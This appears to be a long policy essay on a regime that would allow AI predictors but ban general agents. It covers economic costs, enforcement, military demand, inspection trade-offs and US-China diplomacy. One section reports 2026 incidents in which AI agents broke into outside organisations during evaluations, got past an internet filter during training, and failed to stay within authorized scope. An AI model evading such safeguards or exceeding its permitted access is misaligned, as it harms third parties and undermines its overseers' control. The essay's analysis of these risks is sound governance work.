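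Gwern also argues that agents become more intelligent because they can choose what to learn and compute. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature at which a glue fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing random temperatures would take roughly 1,000 attempts. If she always tests the middle of the remaining range, she needs only ten, because halving the range ten times divides it by 1,024. Gwern finds similar gains when a system chooses which part of an image to examine, how long to work on a hard question, or which examples to train on. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

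Gwern also argues that with enough data to learn when acting helps, an agent should do at least as well as a tool, because it can always decline to act and just answer the question. He concedes that agents are harder to build and can take much more computing power to train.

A predictor could still make many of these choices, because they happen inside the computer and change nothing outside it. It could also tell the engineer which temperature to test next and let her run the test, which takes longer but yields the same information. The argument for agents is stronger when learning takes thousands of quick attempts, as when a robot arm learns to grip, because no person could keep up. A regime could license that kind of training for narrow agents.

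### The case for specialisation

The usual reply is that predictors and agents do different jobs. A large model needs so many training steps that it could never finish them if it had to act in the world and wait for the result each time. It therefore learns most of what it knows by predicting a fixed body of data. Developers then add some further training and software to turn it into a trading agent or a chatbot. On this view, the intelligence lies mainly in the predictor, and an agent is one specialised use of it. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* goes further and argues that narrow tools will outcompete general agents economically.

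The reply fitted the chatbots of early 2023 well, because developers had used almost all of the training computation for predicting text. It fits newer models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro less well, because their developers use much more computation for the later stage of training.

The reply addresses only the claim about intelligence, even where it is right. A company can accept that the predictor provides most of the intelligence and still want an agent built on it. The reply also creates a problem for the regime, because it implies that converting a predictor into an agent is easy.

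### RAND's estimate of what a ban would cost

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a RAND report, compares two imaginary economies between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI agents work alone, copy themselves and can replace a person in any job. The model calculates output as follows:

Tool World output = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Agent World output = K^0.35 × [A × (H + ωN)]^0.65

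K stands for buildings and machines, A for the level of technology, H for human workers and N for agents. The term ω is the number of workers that one agent can replace, which Sytsma sets between 1 and 10. Agents also do research, which raises A, although ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

Sytsma's strongest assumption is that agents and people are perfect substitutes, which is why the model adds H and ωN. An economy can then grow by adding agents alone, without ever running short of people. Sytsma also assumes that researchers have made agents safe and that displaced workers move smoothly into other activities.

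He ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain numbers. Growth averaged 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's, though a minority of runs with explosive growth pulls this average up. Median growth in Agent World was 4.6%, and twenty years at that rate would make its economy only about 65% larger than Tool World's. Tool World grew faster in 2% of the runs.

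The number of agents that a given amount of computing power can support predicted the gap better than anything else Sytsma varied. Nobody knows this number, and his range for it spans a factor of 1,000. The share of national income spent on AI computing and agents' skill at research also mattered a good deal.

The gains in the model come late and depend on agents taking over research almost completely. By 2045, the economy was growing at least 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World where agents made up at least 90% of researchers, but only marginally faster where they made up less than a quarter. If this is right, a country would gain little growth from running a modest number of hidden agents, but an enormous amount from switching over entirely.

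Sytsma estimates that forgoing agents until 2045 would cost between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP, depending on how risk-averse the planner is. For the United States, the lower figure is about $32 trillion. He considers this a fairly low threshold, since avoiding a catastrophe could easily be worth more. If the difference in growth continued indefinitely after 2045, the range would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP. The cost of a thirty-year ban would probably fall between the two ranges.

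A predictor-only regime should cost less than the model implies, because its economy would be richer than Tool World's. In the model, AI tools speed up research but don't directly help a nurse or an accountant work faster, so they add only 3% to output by 2045. Tool World also has no AI workers, whereas the regime would permit self-driving cars and other narrow agents. The model also assumes that agents can perfectly substitute for human workers, which raises the estimated cost. Sytsma acknowledges that growth in Agent World would be much lower if agents still needed people to work alongside them, and notes that studies of current AI suggest they do need them.

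### What companies have gained from agents so far

Demand for AI is large and growing quickly. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annual revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026). Axios put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at close to $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, September 2026). Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and both figures cover everything the companies sell, including agents.

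*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from companies with over $1 billion in revenue said their companies were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%. The survey received 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

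The share of respondents who credited AI with any effect on their organization's operating earnings has so far remained at 37%, and still only about 6% reported a large effect. These shares could stay flat even if companies that were already benefiting gained more. The most successful users were far more likely than others to be scaling up agents other than coding agents (40% against 15%), but they were also more likely to be scaling up chatbots (77% against 45%), so agents may not explain their success. The survey also defines an agent as any system that plans and carries out several steps of a workflow, which includes many narrow agents.

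Software offers the most detailed evidence. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; supervised agents, which edit code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which complete assigned tasks on their own.

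| Tools in use | Increase in commits (saved sets of changes to code) |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% |
| Autocomplete and supervised agents | 140% |
| All of them, including autonomous agents | 180% |

With all the tools in use, developers worked on only 50% more projects and made 30% more software releases. The researchers found more new apps in four large app stores, but no increase in how much people used new apps during the apps' first three months.

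Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the people who still have to review the code and manage releases. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for left and right shoes and infinite for the perfect substitutes in RAND's model. In a simple version with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

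output = [½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3)]^(−1/3)

If code rises from 1 to 2.8 while human effort stays at 1, output rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it to no more than 1.26. The equal weights are only for illustration. The study applies this kind of formula to several stages of production in turn.

The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and its agent users adopted their tools in 2025, before the current models came out. The effect of one supervised agent, Claude Code, rose sharply once a better model became available. Still, an elasticity of 0.25 is far from perfect substitution, which suggests that a ban today would cost much less than RAND's model implies.

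The same bottleneck supports Gwern's argument. A company with nearly three times as many commits but only 30% more releases has a strong reason to let an agent do the reviewing too. The benefit of breaking the rule could therefore rise quickly once agents became good enough to replace the reviewers.

### How much of the demand predictors could serve

Most business users of AI still rely mainly on systems that answer questions. In the McKinsey survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations were scaling up chatbots, compared with about 20% for agents and a similar share for coding agents. A good predictor could replace much of what people do with chatbots, though it would be worse at some writing tasks, such as composing a cheerful birthday message.

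Agents are most common in IT, where 12% of respondents reported scaling them, followed by knowledge management at 11% and software engineering at 10%. Knowledge management largely means finding and explaining what an organization already knows, so a predictor could do much of that work. Manufacturing, at 3%, would mostly need narrow agents such as robots.

In software, how well the industry could do without general agents depends on how the regime treats coding assistants. Autocomplete, the tool most like a predictor, increased releases by about 10%, and supervised agents added about another 20%. Together they account for almost all of the 30% rise, leaving little for autonomous agents. The method may undercount autonomous agents' contribution, because it credits them only with work they submit themselves. The industry would keep most of the measured gain in releases if the regime licensed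 assistants that work beside a developer, but would lose about two-thirds of it if the regime permitted only autocomplete.

Agents probably account for a larger share of spending than of users. Tinkoff and colleagues report that companies increasingly treat chatbots as a routine expense, like office software, while agentic programming and complex reasoning use so much computation that bills keep rising even as prices fall. Cloutier and colleagues also link much of Anthropic's growth to coding and agent work. Predictors could therefore serve most of today's customers but might not bring in most of today's revenue, so AI companies would resist the regime.

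### Voluntary restraint in 2026

The incidents of 2026 tested whether companies would hold back agents at their own expense. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). According to OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it held its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Six days later, it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

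Anthropic had a similar experience. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) describes break-ins during badly configured evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after publishing that post.

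OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again in September. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that an agent had got past an internet filter during training, and that OpenAI responded by pausing other training, testing and tool use for those models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

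The clearest case of a company giving up sales came at the end of that month. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI dropped the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. But the company could still sell GPT-6 Astra.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already removed a pledge in February to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A company that expects rivals to take its customers has good reason to set such a condition. Competition continued that autumn, when Moonshot and Anthropic both released new models.

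The companies did show some restraint by stopping when their own agents caused trouble. But the pauses with a known length lasted only weeks, each company decided when to restart, and customers could still buy existing agents. A thirty-year ban would last about 780 times as long as a two-week pause and would remove those agents too. These events are a good reason not to rely on voluntary restraint. They are weaker evidence about an enforced ban, which would bind competitors at the same time and so remove the main reason for Anthropic's condition.

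### Ways to reduce the pull

A ban deters a company only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain:

penalty needed > gain from cheating ÷ chance of getting caught

If a hidden agent saves a company $10 million a year and inspectors have a 5% chance of finding it in that year, the penalty has to exceed $200 million to deter this. Many companies could not pay that much, so governments would also need to reduce the gain from cheating or make it easier to detect.

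Licensing narrow agents does the most to reduce the gain from general agents, because it gives customers part of what they want. For example, a regulator could approve an agent that processes invoices using only a fixed list of accounts and tools. Licensing supervised coding assistants would be the most valuable and the most dangerous option, since the programs they write could do almost anything.

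Liability would make developers or users pay for the harm their agents cause. This would encourage careful testing of narrow agents, but it would do little to enforce the ban, because a forbidden agent that works well harms nobody and so leads to no claims. Liability would also not deter a small company from risking a disaster that would cost far more than the company owns.

Compulsory insurance would partly solve that problem. Insurers stand to lose money, so they have reason to read the logs and refuse to cover careless operators. But they would have little history to use in setting premiums, and one flaw in a popular model could cause thousands of claims on the same day. Governments might have to cover the largest losses, which would give insurers less reason to check operators.

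A tax on autonomy would apply to work that software does without supervision. If a person with a predictor can do a job for $150 and an agent can do it for $50, a tax of just over $100 would make the agent more expensive. As agents became cheaper, the tax would have to rise towards the full $150. The tax would also apply to harmless machines such as delivery robots unless the law exempted them, and companies would try to qualify for any exemption.

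Governments could also buy predictor services in bulk for hospitals, schools and laboratories. This would replace some of AI companies' lost income and give them a reason to build good predictors. Replacing half of the reported revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would cost nearly $70 billion a year, which is a large sum but small compared with RAND's estimate of the cost of a ban. These purchases would not satisfy customers who want a machine to do a whole job.

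Governments would compensate companies for agents and equipment they could no longer use. No government could afford to replace all the growth projected in RAND's model, so payments would have to cover past investment but not hoped-for profits. An early cut-off date would stop companies from building more agents just to claim compensation for them. Paying in annual instalments, each conditional on an inspection, would give companies a continuing reason to comply.

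| Measure | Who gains from cheating | How the cheating might show |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed narrow agents | Licence holders who let an agent take on other kinds of work | The agent uses accounts or tools that are not on its list |
| Liability | Owners who put risky agents in companies with few assets | New subsidiaries do the riskiest work and own almost nothing |
| Insurance | Operators who describe a general agent as narrow, and insurers who don't check | Premiums are unusually low, or claims come from unrelated trades |
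| Tax on autonomy | Companies that record a token approval as supervision | One clerk approves thousands of actions an hour |
| Public purchase of predictor services | Suppliers who secretly use agents to deliver faster or more cheaply | The service contacts outside systems that it does not need for answering |
| Compensation | Companies that take the money and continue elsewhere | Staff, chips and customers move to a related company abroad |

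Inspectors could also compare how much work a company starts and how much it finishes. In the GitHub study, commits rose far more than releases because people still had to review the code. If a company's releases began to rise as fast as its commits while its staff stayed the same size, an agent might have taken over the reviewing. The company might instead have improved its testing, so the pattern would justify an inspection but not a fine.

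Competitors might notice violations of the ban before inspectors did. A company with a licensed invoice agent would lose business to a rival that secretly ran a general agent, and it would know the trade well enough to find the rival's prices suspicious. Licensing would give some companies a commercial reason to help enforce the ban, if reporting a rival was more profitable than copying it.

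## Keeping governments and armed forces inside the regime

Licences, taxes and fines can restrain companies because governments enforce them. Nobody has the same power over governments. Under a predictor-only regime, each government would have to do without general agents while trusting that its rivals had done the same. Armed forces may want these agents more than any company does, and they can legally keep their work secret.

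### What armed forces would gain from general agents

An army that can find and strike targets before the enemy moves them has a large advantage, and AI already helps with this. Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, told Congress that AI tools helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks and cut targeting times from days to seconds (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). He was describing Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began in early 2026. He was also asking Congress to pay for more of these tools, so he had reason to make them look effective.

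A predictor could supply much of this speed, because sorting drone footage and ranking targets doesn't require software to act. Human approval need not be the bottleneck. If US forces struck those 13,000 targets over ten weeks, they struck about 186 a day. Spending an hour checking each target for civilians and mistakes would take about 23 officers a day, working eight-hour shifts.

Humans cannot approve each shot when an attack lasts only seconds. A missile that travels a kilometre a second and appears 20 kilometres away leaves 20 seconds to respond. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that fire at such missiles automatically. These guns are narrow agents, so the regime could permit them.

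A general agent would be faster at combining different kinds of work. Within a minute of an attack, it could reroute aircraft, move a fuel convoy and jam a radar, while a human staff would still be calling the people responsible for each. The Washington Times (2026) reported that executives of Scale AI, which sells AI to the military, expect groups of agents to plan and carry out complex actions faster than any officer could. But no public trial has shown how much such a system would improve on a well-drilled staff supported by fast analysis.

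Loss of communications is a harder problem for a predictor-only regime, because a jammed drone or a submerged submarine can't consult a predictor in a guarded data centre. The Pentagon plans to take computers into the field. Stanley describes self-contained data centres of up to one megawatt that would travel by truck, train or ship and analyse footage without an outside connection. A crew could question a predictor on such a machine and make its own decisions, although an enemy might capture the predictor's weights. An unmanned craft has no crew to make those decisions. A narrow agent would be enough to hunt mines or follow a route, but it would cope badly if a hospital ship had anchored in the minefield. A general agent would be most useful in situations that nobody had planned for.

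The gap is probably widest in hacking. The simulated attack that GPT-5.5 completed would take an expert about 20 hours, so attacking 1,000 similar networks by hand would take ten experts about a year. With enough chips, copies of an agent could attack them all at once. A predictor could point out flaws and estimate which attack would work, but people would still have to carry out each attack. Narrow agents could handle routine defence, such as installing patches and disconnecting infected machines. Attacking is harder to license as a narrow task, because an agent that breaks into unfamiliar networks has to improvise.

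In weapons research, predictors could do much of what general agents would do, since one of the main uses of predictors is to propose theories and choose experiments. General agents would add labour, with thousands of copies writing control software and running simulations around the clock, but they would still have to wait for factories and test ranges. If physical testing and production take up half of a ten-year programme, the programme would still take five years even if the design work were instant. These delays don't apply to software, including the software for better agents.

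### What the United States is building

The US Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a January memorandum. Its head, Pete Hegseth, described military AI as a race and told senior staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably an AI does what its users intend. He wanted the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. He also ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, so that suppliers could not forbid lawful military uses.

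One of the strategy's seven lead projects is Agent Network, which develops agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Officials were more cautious when the Department of War launched the project in June. They said in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that agents would continuously scan intelligence and give commanders options within seconds, but would not select or strike targets themselves. If that remains true, a predictor with fixed, auditable search code could do much of the job.

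Agents are also spreading through the department's offices. Stanley reports that the department's AI platform has 1.2 million users and has deployed more than 60,000 agents. His examples are agents that search the US Code or answer questions about the law of armed conflict. These would mostly count as predictors under this regime, so the figure is weak evidence of how many general agents the Pentagon runs. But the platform also gives staff the leading commercial models, some of which are general agents.

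Drones have a separate programme. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners want it operating by 1 October 2027. The command needs approval from Congress, though according to the memo Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress did not pass legislation. The command's stated mission is to field cheap unmanned systems in large numbers. Most of these would probably be narrow agents or remotely piloted machines, so a regime could permit them.

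### What China is trying to buy

China publishes less about its programmes, but the People's Liberation Army (PLA) advertises for suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines thousands of its requests from 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked for systems to support decisions at every level, from national strategy to the choice of targets, and for sensors that could find American ships and submarines. Most of the contracts were small and ran for three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting.

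A predictor could meet many of these requests. The PLA hopes that decision-support systems will make up for weaknesses it sees in its own officers. China's leaders distrust their chain of command and fear being overwhelmed in a fast-moving conflict, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Such leaders might welcome a predictor that gives them an independent view of the war, or they might prefer an agent that carries out their orders without relying on the officers they distrust.

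Some Chinese military writers favour more autonomy. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the PLA's official newspaper published an article in September 2025 predicting that air warfare would "inevitably" become "intelligentized", the PLA's word for fighting with AI throughout. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* describes PLA-linked research on lethal drone swarms that would fight in cities with little human oversight. These sources show ambition more than working weapons. The purchasing requests also predate today's best agents, and the PLA may want different things now.

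Chinese military researchers already build on civilian AI models. The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) describes university teams that adapted DeepSeek's models to combine intelligence from many sources and write assessments for commanders. They would still have those models after a ban on new general agents.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel threatened and arm in response, even if neither wants a war. A Chinese planner who reads that the Pentagon has deployed 60,000 agents can't tell how many of them only search legal texts. An American planner can't tell whether a new Chinese drone swarm runs on narrow software or on a general agent. Both have reason to assume the worst, and a government that thinks this way will start its own secret programme when

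chance that the rival is cheating × loss from facing its agents without any > cost of a secret programme

If the loss would be a hundred times the cost, including the risk of exposure, a suspicion of just over 1% is enough to make a secret programme worthwhile. The formula assumes that the programme would prevent the whole loss, but even if it prevented only a tenth, a suspicion of just over 10% would be enough. Rumours about the first secret programme then make a second one more likely.

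Inspections should reduce the suspicion, but they have a cost of their own. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two political scientists, set out the problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Two rivals who both arm end up about as strong relative to each other as if neither had, but poorer. They should therefore both prefer an agreement, yet such agreements have been very rare. Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal where a state's forces are, how they work and how to defeat them. So an agreement is possible only if

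inspection needed to prove compliance ≤ inspection that a state can safely allow

If even the least intrusive inspection that could verify compliance would make a state easier to attack, no treaty is acceptable, even when both sides want one. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off between verification and security in Iraq's dealings with weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, in great-power rivalry between the world wars, and in the Cold War. In Iraq, inspectors looking for hidden weapons also learned about the security services that protected Saddam Hussein.

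Their account allows for some inspection. In a November 2025 white paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that China had accepted 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, about 25 a year since the treaty took effect in 1997. Of these, 508 were at civilian industrial sites. A pesticide factory has trade secrets, but knowing its layout would give a rival little advantage in a war.

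### Why data centres make the trade-off worse

A data centre can serve civilian and military users on the same day. Hegseth's strategy relies on this, because he wants the armed forces to benefit from the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies are investing in AI. Inspectors searching such a site for hidden agents would have to read its customers' questions, and they would learn from an army's questions what it plans to attack and what it doesn't know.

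Even a list of sites is sensitive. Stanley told Congress that Iran had fired drones and missiles at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the campaign. MIRI's draft agreement would require governments to register the location of every large data centre, which would give their rivals something close to a list of targets. Satellites can find the largest sites anyway, but they don't show which ones the army depends on.

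It would help if governments kept military work out of commercial data centres and opened those centres to full inspection. At military sites, inspectors would only count chips and check the cables, without reading users' questions. This would protect war plans but leave a large amount of computing power that inspectors could not examine closely.

The biggest military data centres the Pentagon plans would use at least 100 megawatts each and train models on secret data. An H100, with its share of servers and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so one such site could run roughly 70,000 of them. At the speed MIRI assumes, they would pass its limit of 10^24 FLOP in about four hours and could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about twelve weeks. Even a one-megawatt data centre on a truck could hold 700 H100s, more than 40 times what the MIRI draft allows outside declared sites. It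 would pass the same limit in 17 days, and inspectors who found it might lose track of it when it moved.

The cabling limits that Scher and Thiergart proposed could stop a military site from training a large model, but not from running a general agent trained elsewhere. Confidential computing might prevent that too, but both armies would have to trust the same chips in wartime, when each would have the most reason to suspect the other of tampering with them.

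### The talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks on autonomous weapons are the closest existing attempt to limit military AI, though they are only indirect evidence about a ban on general agents. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) defines these weapons as systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Existing humanitarian law applies to them, but countries have not agreed on specific prohibitions.

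At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons reached a compromise. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a finished, binding treaty by the end of the year. The Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had voted in October for negotiations on an instrument.

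About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Diplomats told news agencies that Russian objections to procedure had already forced some formal sessions to be cancelled, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Some observers and former officers now think governments should prepare to negotiate outside the UN framework.

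Supporters of a ban could then agree on stronger rules among themselves, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might stay out. Such an agreement could still be worthwhile for a weapon that kills people one at a time, because every army that gives it up reduces the harm. A similar agreement would help a predictor-only regime much less, since one major power with general agents could be enough to end the regime.

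A treaty on autonomous weapons might also fail to restrict general agents. A missile that recognises a radar by its signal and attacks it is an autonomous weapon, but the regime would count it as a narrow agent. A general agent could plan a blockade, hire ships and forge documents without firing at anything, so the treaty might not cover it. Even if the Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons fully succeeded, general agents could still need separate negotiations.

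### Where AI laws stop

Existing AI laws would not fill the gap. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes matters of national defence. In the United States, companies' terms of use have set some limits, but the "any lawful use" clause would remove them from military contracts.

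If drafters built the regime on these laws, it would have the same exemption. An army could then legally train an agent to run a war, even though a company could lose its licence for letting one manage its purchasing. The exemption would also attract civilian laboratories, because they would need only a defence contract to continue their work on general agents.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

American and Chinese officials are talking about AI again after a poor start. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at a first meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated fears of runaway AI as academic and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security advisor, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Still, both governments agreed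 in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The agreement didn't need inspectors, perhaps because a state that broke it would endanger itself first.

At their summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Before the summit, officials discussed uncontrolled behavior by AI agents and cyberattacks by groups outside government, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

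In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. But in mid-November the next round of talks had not yet taken place. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

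Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to cover accidents, such as an agent that breaks into foreign websites or shuts down a hospital. Each government would first need a law requiring its companies to report such events. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, and Trump doesn't want to share the American lead.

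Trump has also rejected limits at home. In late September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*. Days later he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) describes as self-policing. The accord is voluntary and doesn't commit any government to forgo agents.

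China's official position sounds more favourable to international rules. Its white paper calls for the UN to play the central role in governing AI and other new technologies, and rejects rules that blocs of countries write for everyone else. Guterres has also called for an international framework on AI risks. But a process open to every country would be slow, as the weapons talks have been. If the United States and China wrote a treaty first, many other countries would see it as a bloc writing rules for everyone else.

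None of these governments has offered to give up general agents. The incident channel could still help a later regime, because officials who had handled a few real accidents together would have some experience of judging each other's reports. CSET's analysts think the two countries are unlikely to make binding commitments on military decision-support systems, but could develop shared technical standards and norms through further talks.

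### Three ways to treat the armed forces

A treaty could hold armies to the same rules as companies, exempt narrow military agents from licensing and detailed inspection, or let a few governments keep small general-agent programmes under shared supervision.

| Design | What inspectors would have to check | Likely objectors | First sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No military exemption | Every military computer that could run a general agent, as well as the software in drones and missiles | Armed forces and intelligence agencies in every major power | A government declares ordinary data centres secret or keeps postponing inspections |
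| Exemption for narrow agents only | Whether each exempt system keeps to one task, and whether other software links several of them | Commanders who want one system for all their forces, and campaigners against autonomous weapons | Armies ask suppliers for a single system to run several kinds of mission |
| Shared right to a small agent programme for defence | All the chips, staff and results at a few known sites, and whether weights leave them | Countries without a programme, and voters who expected a real ban | A host asks for more chips or sends the foreign observers home |

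A treaty with no exemptions would be the simplest to explain, and it would leave civilian laboratories no exempt place to move their agents. It would also face Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, since inspectors would have to read the software of weapons that work partly because the enemy doesn't understand them. An army that let a rival read its missile-defence code would show it how to get a missile through. The governments that refused binding rules on autonomous weapons in November would have even more reason to refuse this treaty.

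Exempting narrow agents would let armed forces keep automatic ship defences and most drones. If the regime limited the memory in each machine, inspectors could check some of them without reading their code. A compressed copy of Qwen 3.5 Flash takes up about 18 gigabytes, so a 10-gigabyte limit would keep it off a drone. The limit would have to fall as smaller models improved, and inspectors would still have to check military data centres, because a drone can take orders by radio from a model running there.

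The greater danger in this design is that armies would link their narrow agents into a general one. The Autonomous Warfare Command would exist to bring such systems together, so its engineers might gradually create a general agent without anyone ordering it. Outsiders might notice early if the PLA kept publishing its requests for suppliers, but it could stop once it knew that inspectors were reading them.

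The United States and China could run a shared programme to prepare for the rogue agent that Bengio and colleagues warn about. Each could keep one site with 1,000 H100s, where staff would study captured agents and test defences against them, and let the other's observers live there. The compressed weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro fill 18 H100s, so each site could run at most about 55 copies of a model that size. Observers would have to see nearly everything at the two sites, but neither host would need to keep its ordinary war plans there.

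The drawback is that both countries would still have working general agents and people who knew how to improve them. If the treaty collapsed, they could copy the weights to thousands of chips within days, whereas a country that had kept only predictors would first have to turn one into an agent. A site with 1,000 H100s could also exceed MIRI's training limit in 12 days, so the observers would have to watch for training as well as theft. Other countries would see that the two powers had forbidden general agents to everyone else but kept their own. A single joint site would reduce the rivalry between the two hosts, but each would have to share its best methods, which Trump has already refused to do.

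The exemption for narrow agents would require the smallest change in what armies now say they do. The Pentagon insists that commanders make every targeting decision in Agent Network, and most of the PLA's published requests are for sensors and advice. But the exemption would work only if governments separated their military data centres from civilian ones and accepted some inspection of both. Before signing anything, they could test how much inspection is safe. Each side could open one modest system to the other's inspectors, such as a mine-hunting boat and the small data centre that supports it, then ask its own officers whether the inspectors had learned anything they shouldn't have.

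## Deterring and answering a secret agent programme

Any inspection that armed forces would accept will miss some things, so the members of a predictor-only regime would need a plan in case a government builds general agents in secret. Finding the programme helps only if others still have time to respond before the breakout gives that government a decisive advantage. If this response window gets too short, the regime no longer protects its members.

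### How quickly a follower catches up

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) how long the window has to be and how fast it shrinks. The model covers a three-year pause on more capable AI between two countries, so the results are only indirect evidence about a lasting ban on agents.

One country leads and the other follows six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already worked out:

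follower's speed = own research + 10.6% of the remaining gap each month

At first, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy each month, so it slows down. It therefore needs 12 months to catch up, although it started only six months behind.

During the pause, both countries stop making their AI more capable but continue their safety research and keep adding chips. The capability gap between them stays the same, so a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to close it with. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that the speed of research rises with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating one year into the pause could catch up in 8.61 months, and one that starts after two years could catch up in 5.74 months.

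### Why a government might cheat

Gan gives each government a payoff for each outcome:

payoff = chance of avoiding catastrophe × (value of surviving + value of control) − costs

Surviving is worth 1. Strategic control, the power that comes from having the best AI, is worth 4, and the two countries split it equally unless one breaks out and the other doesn't respond. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

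| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries cooperate | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival doesn't answer | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

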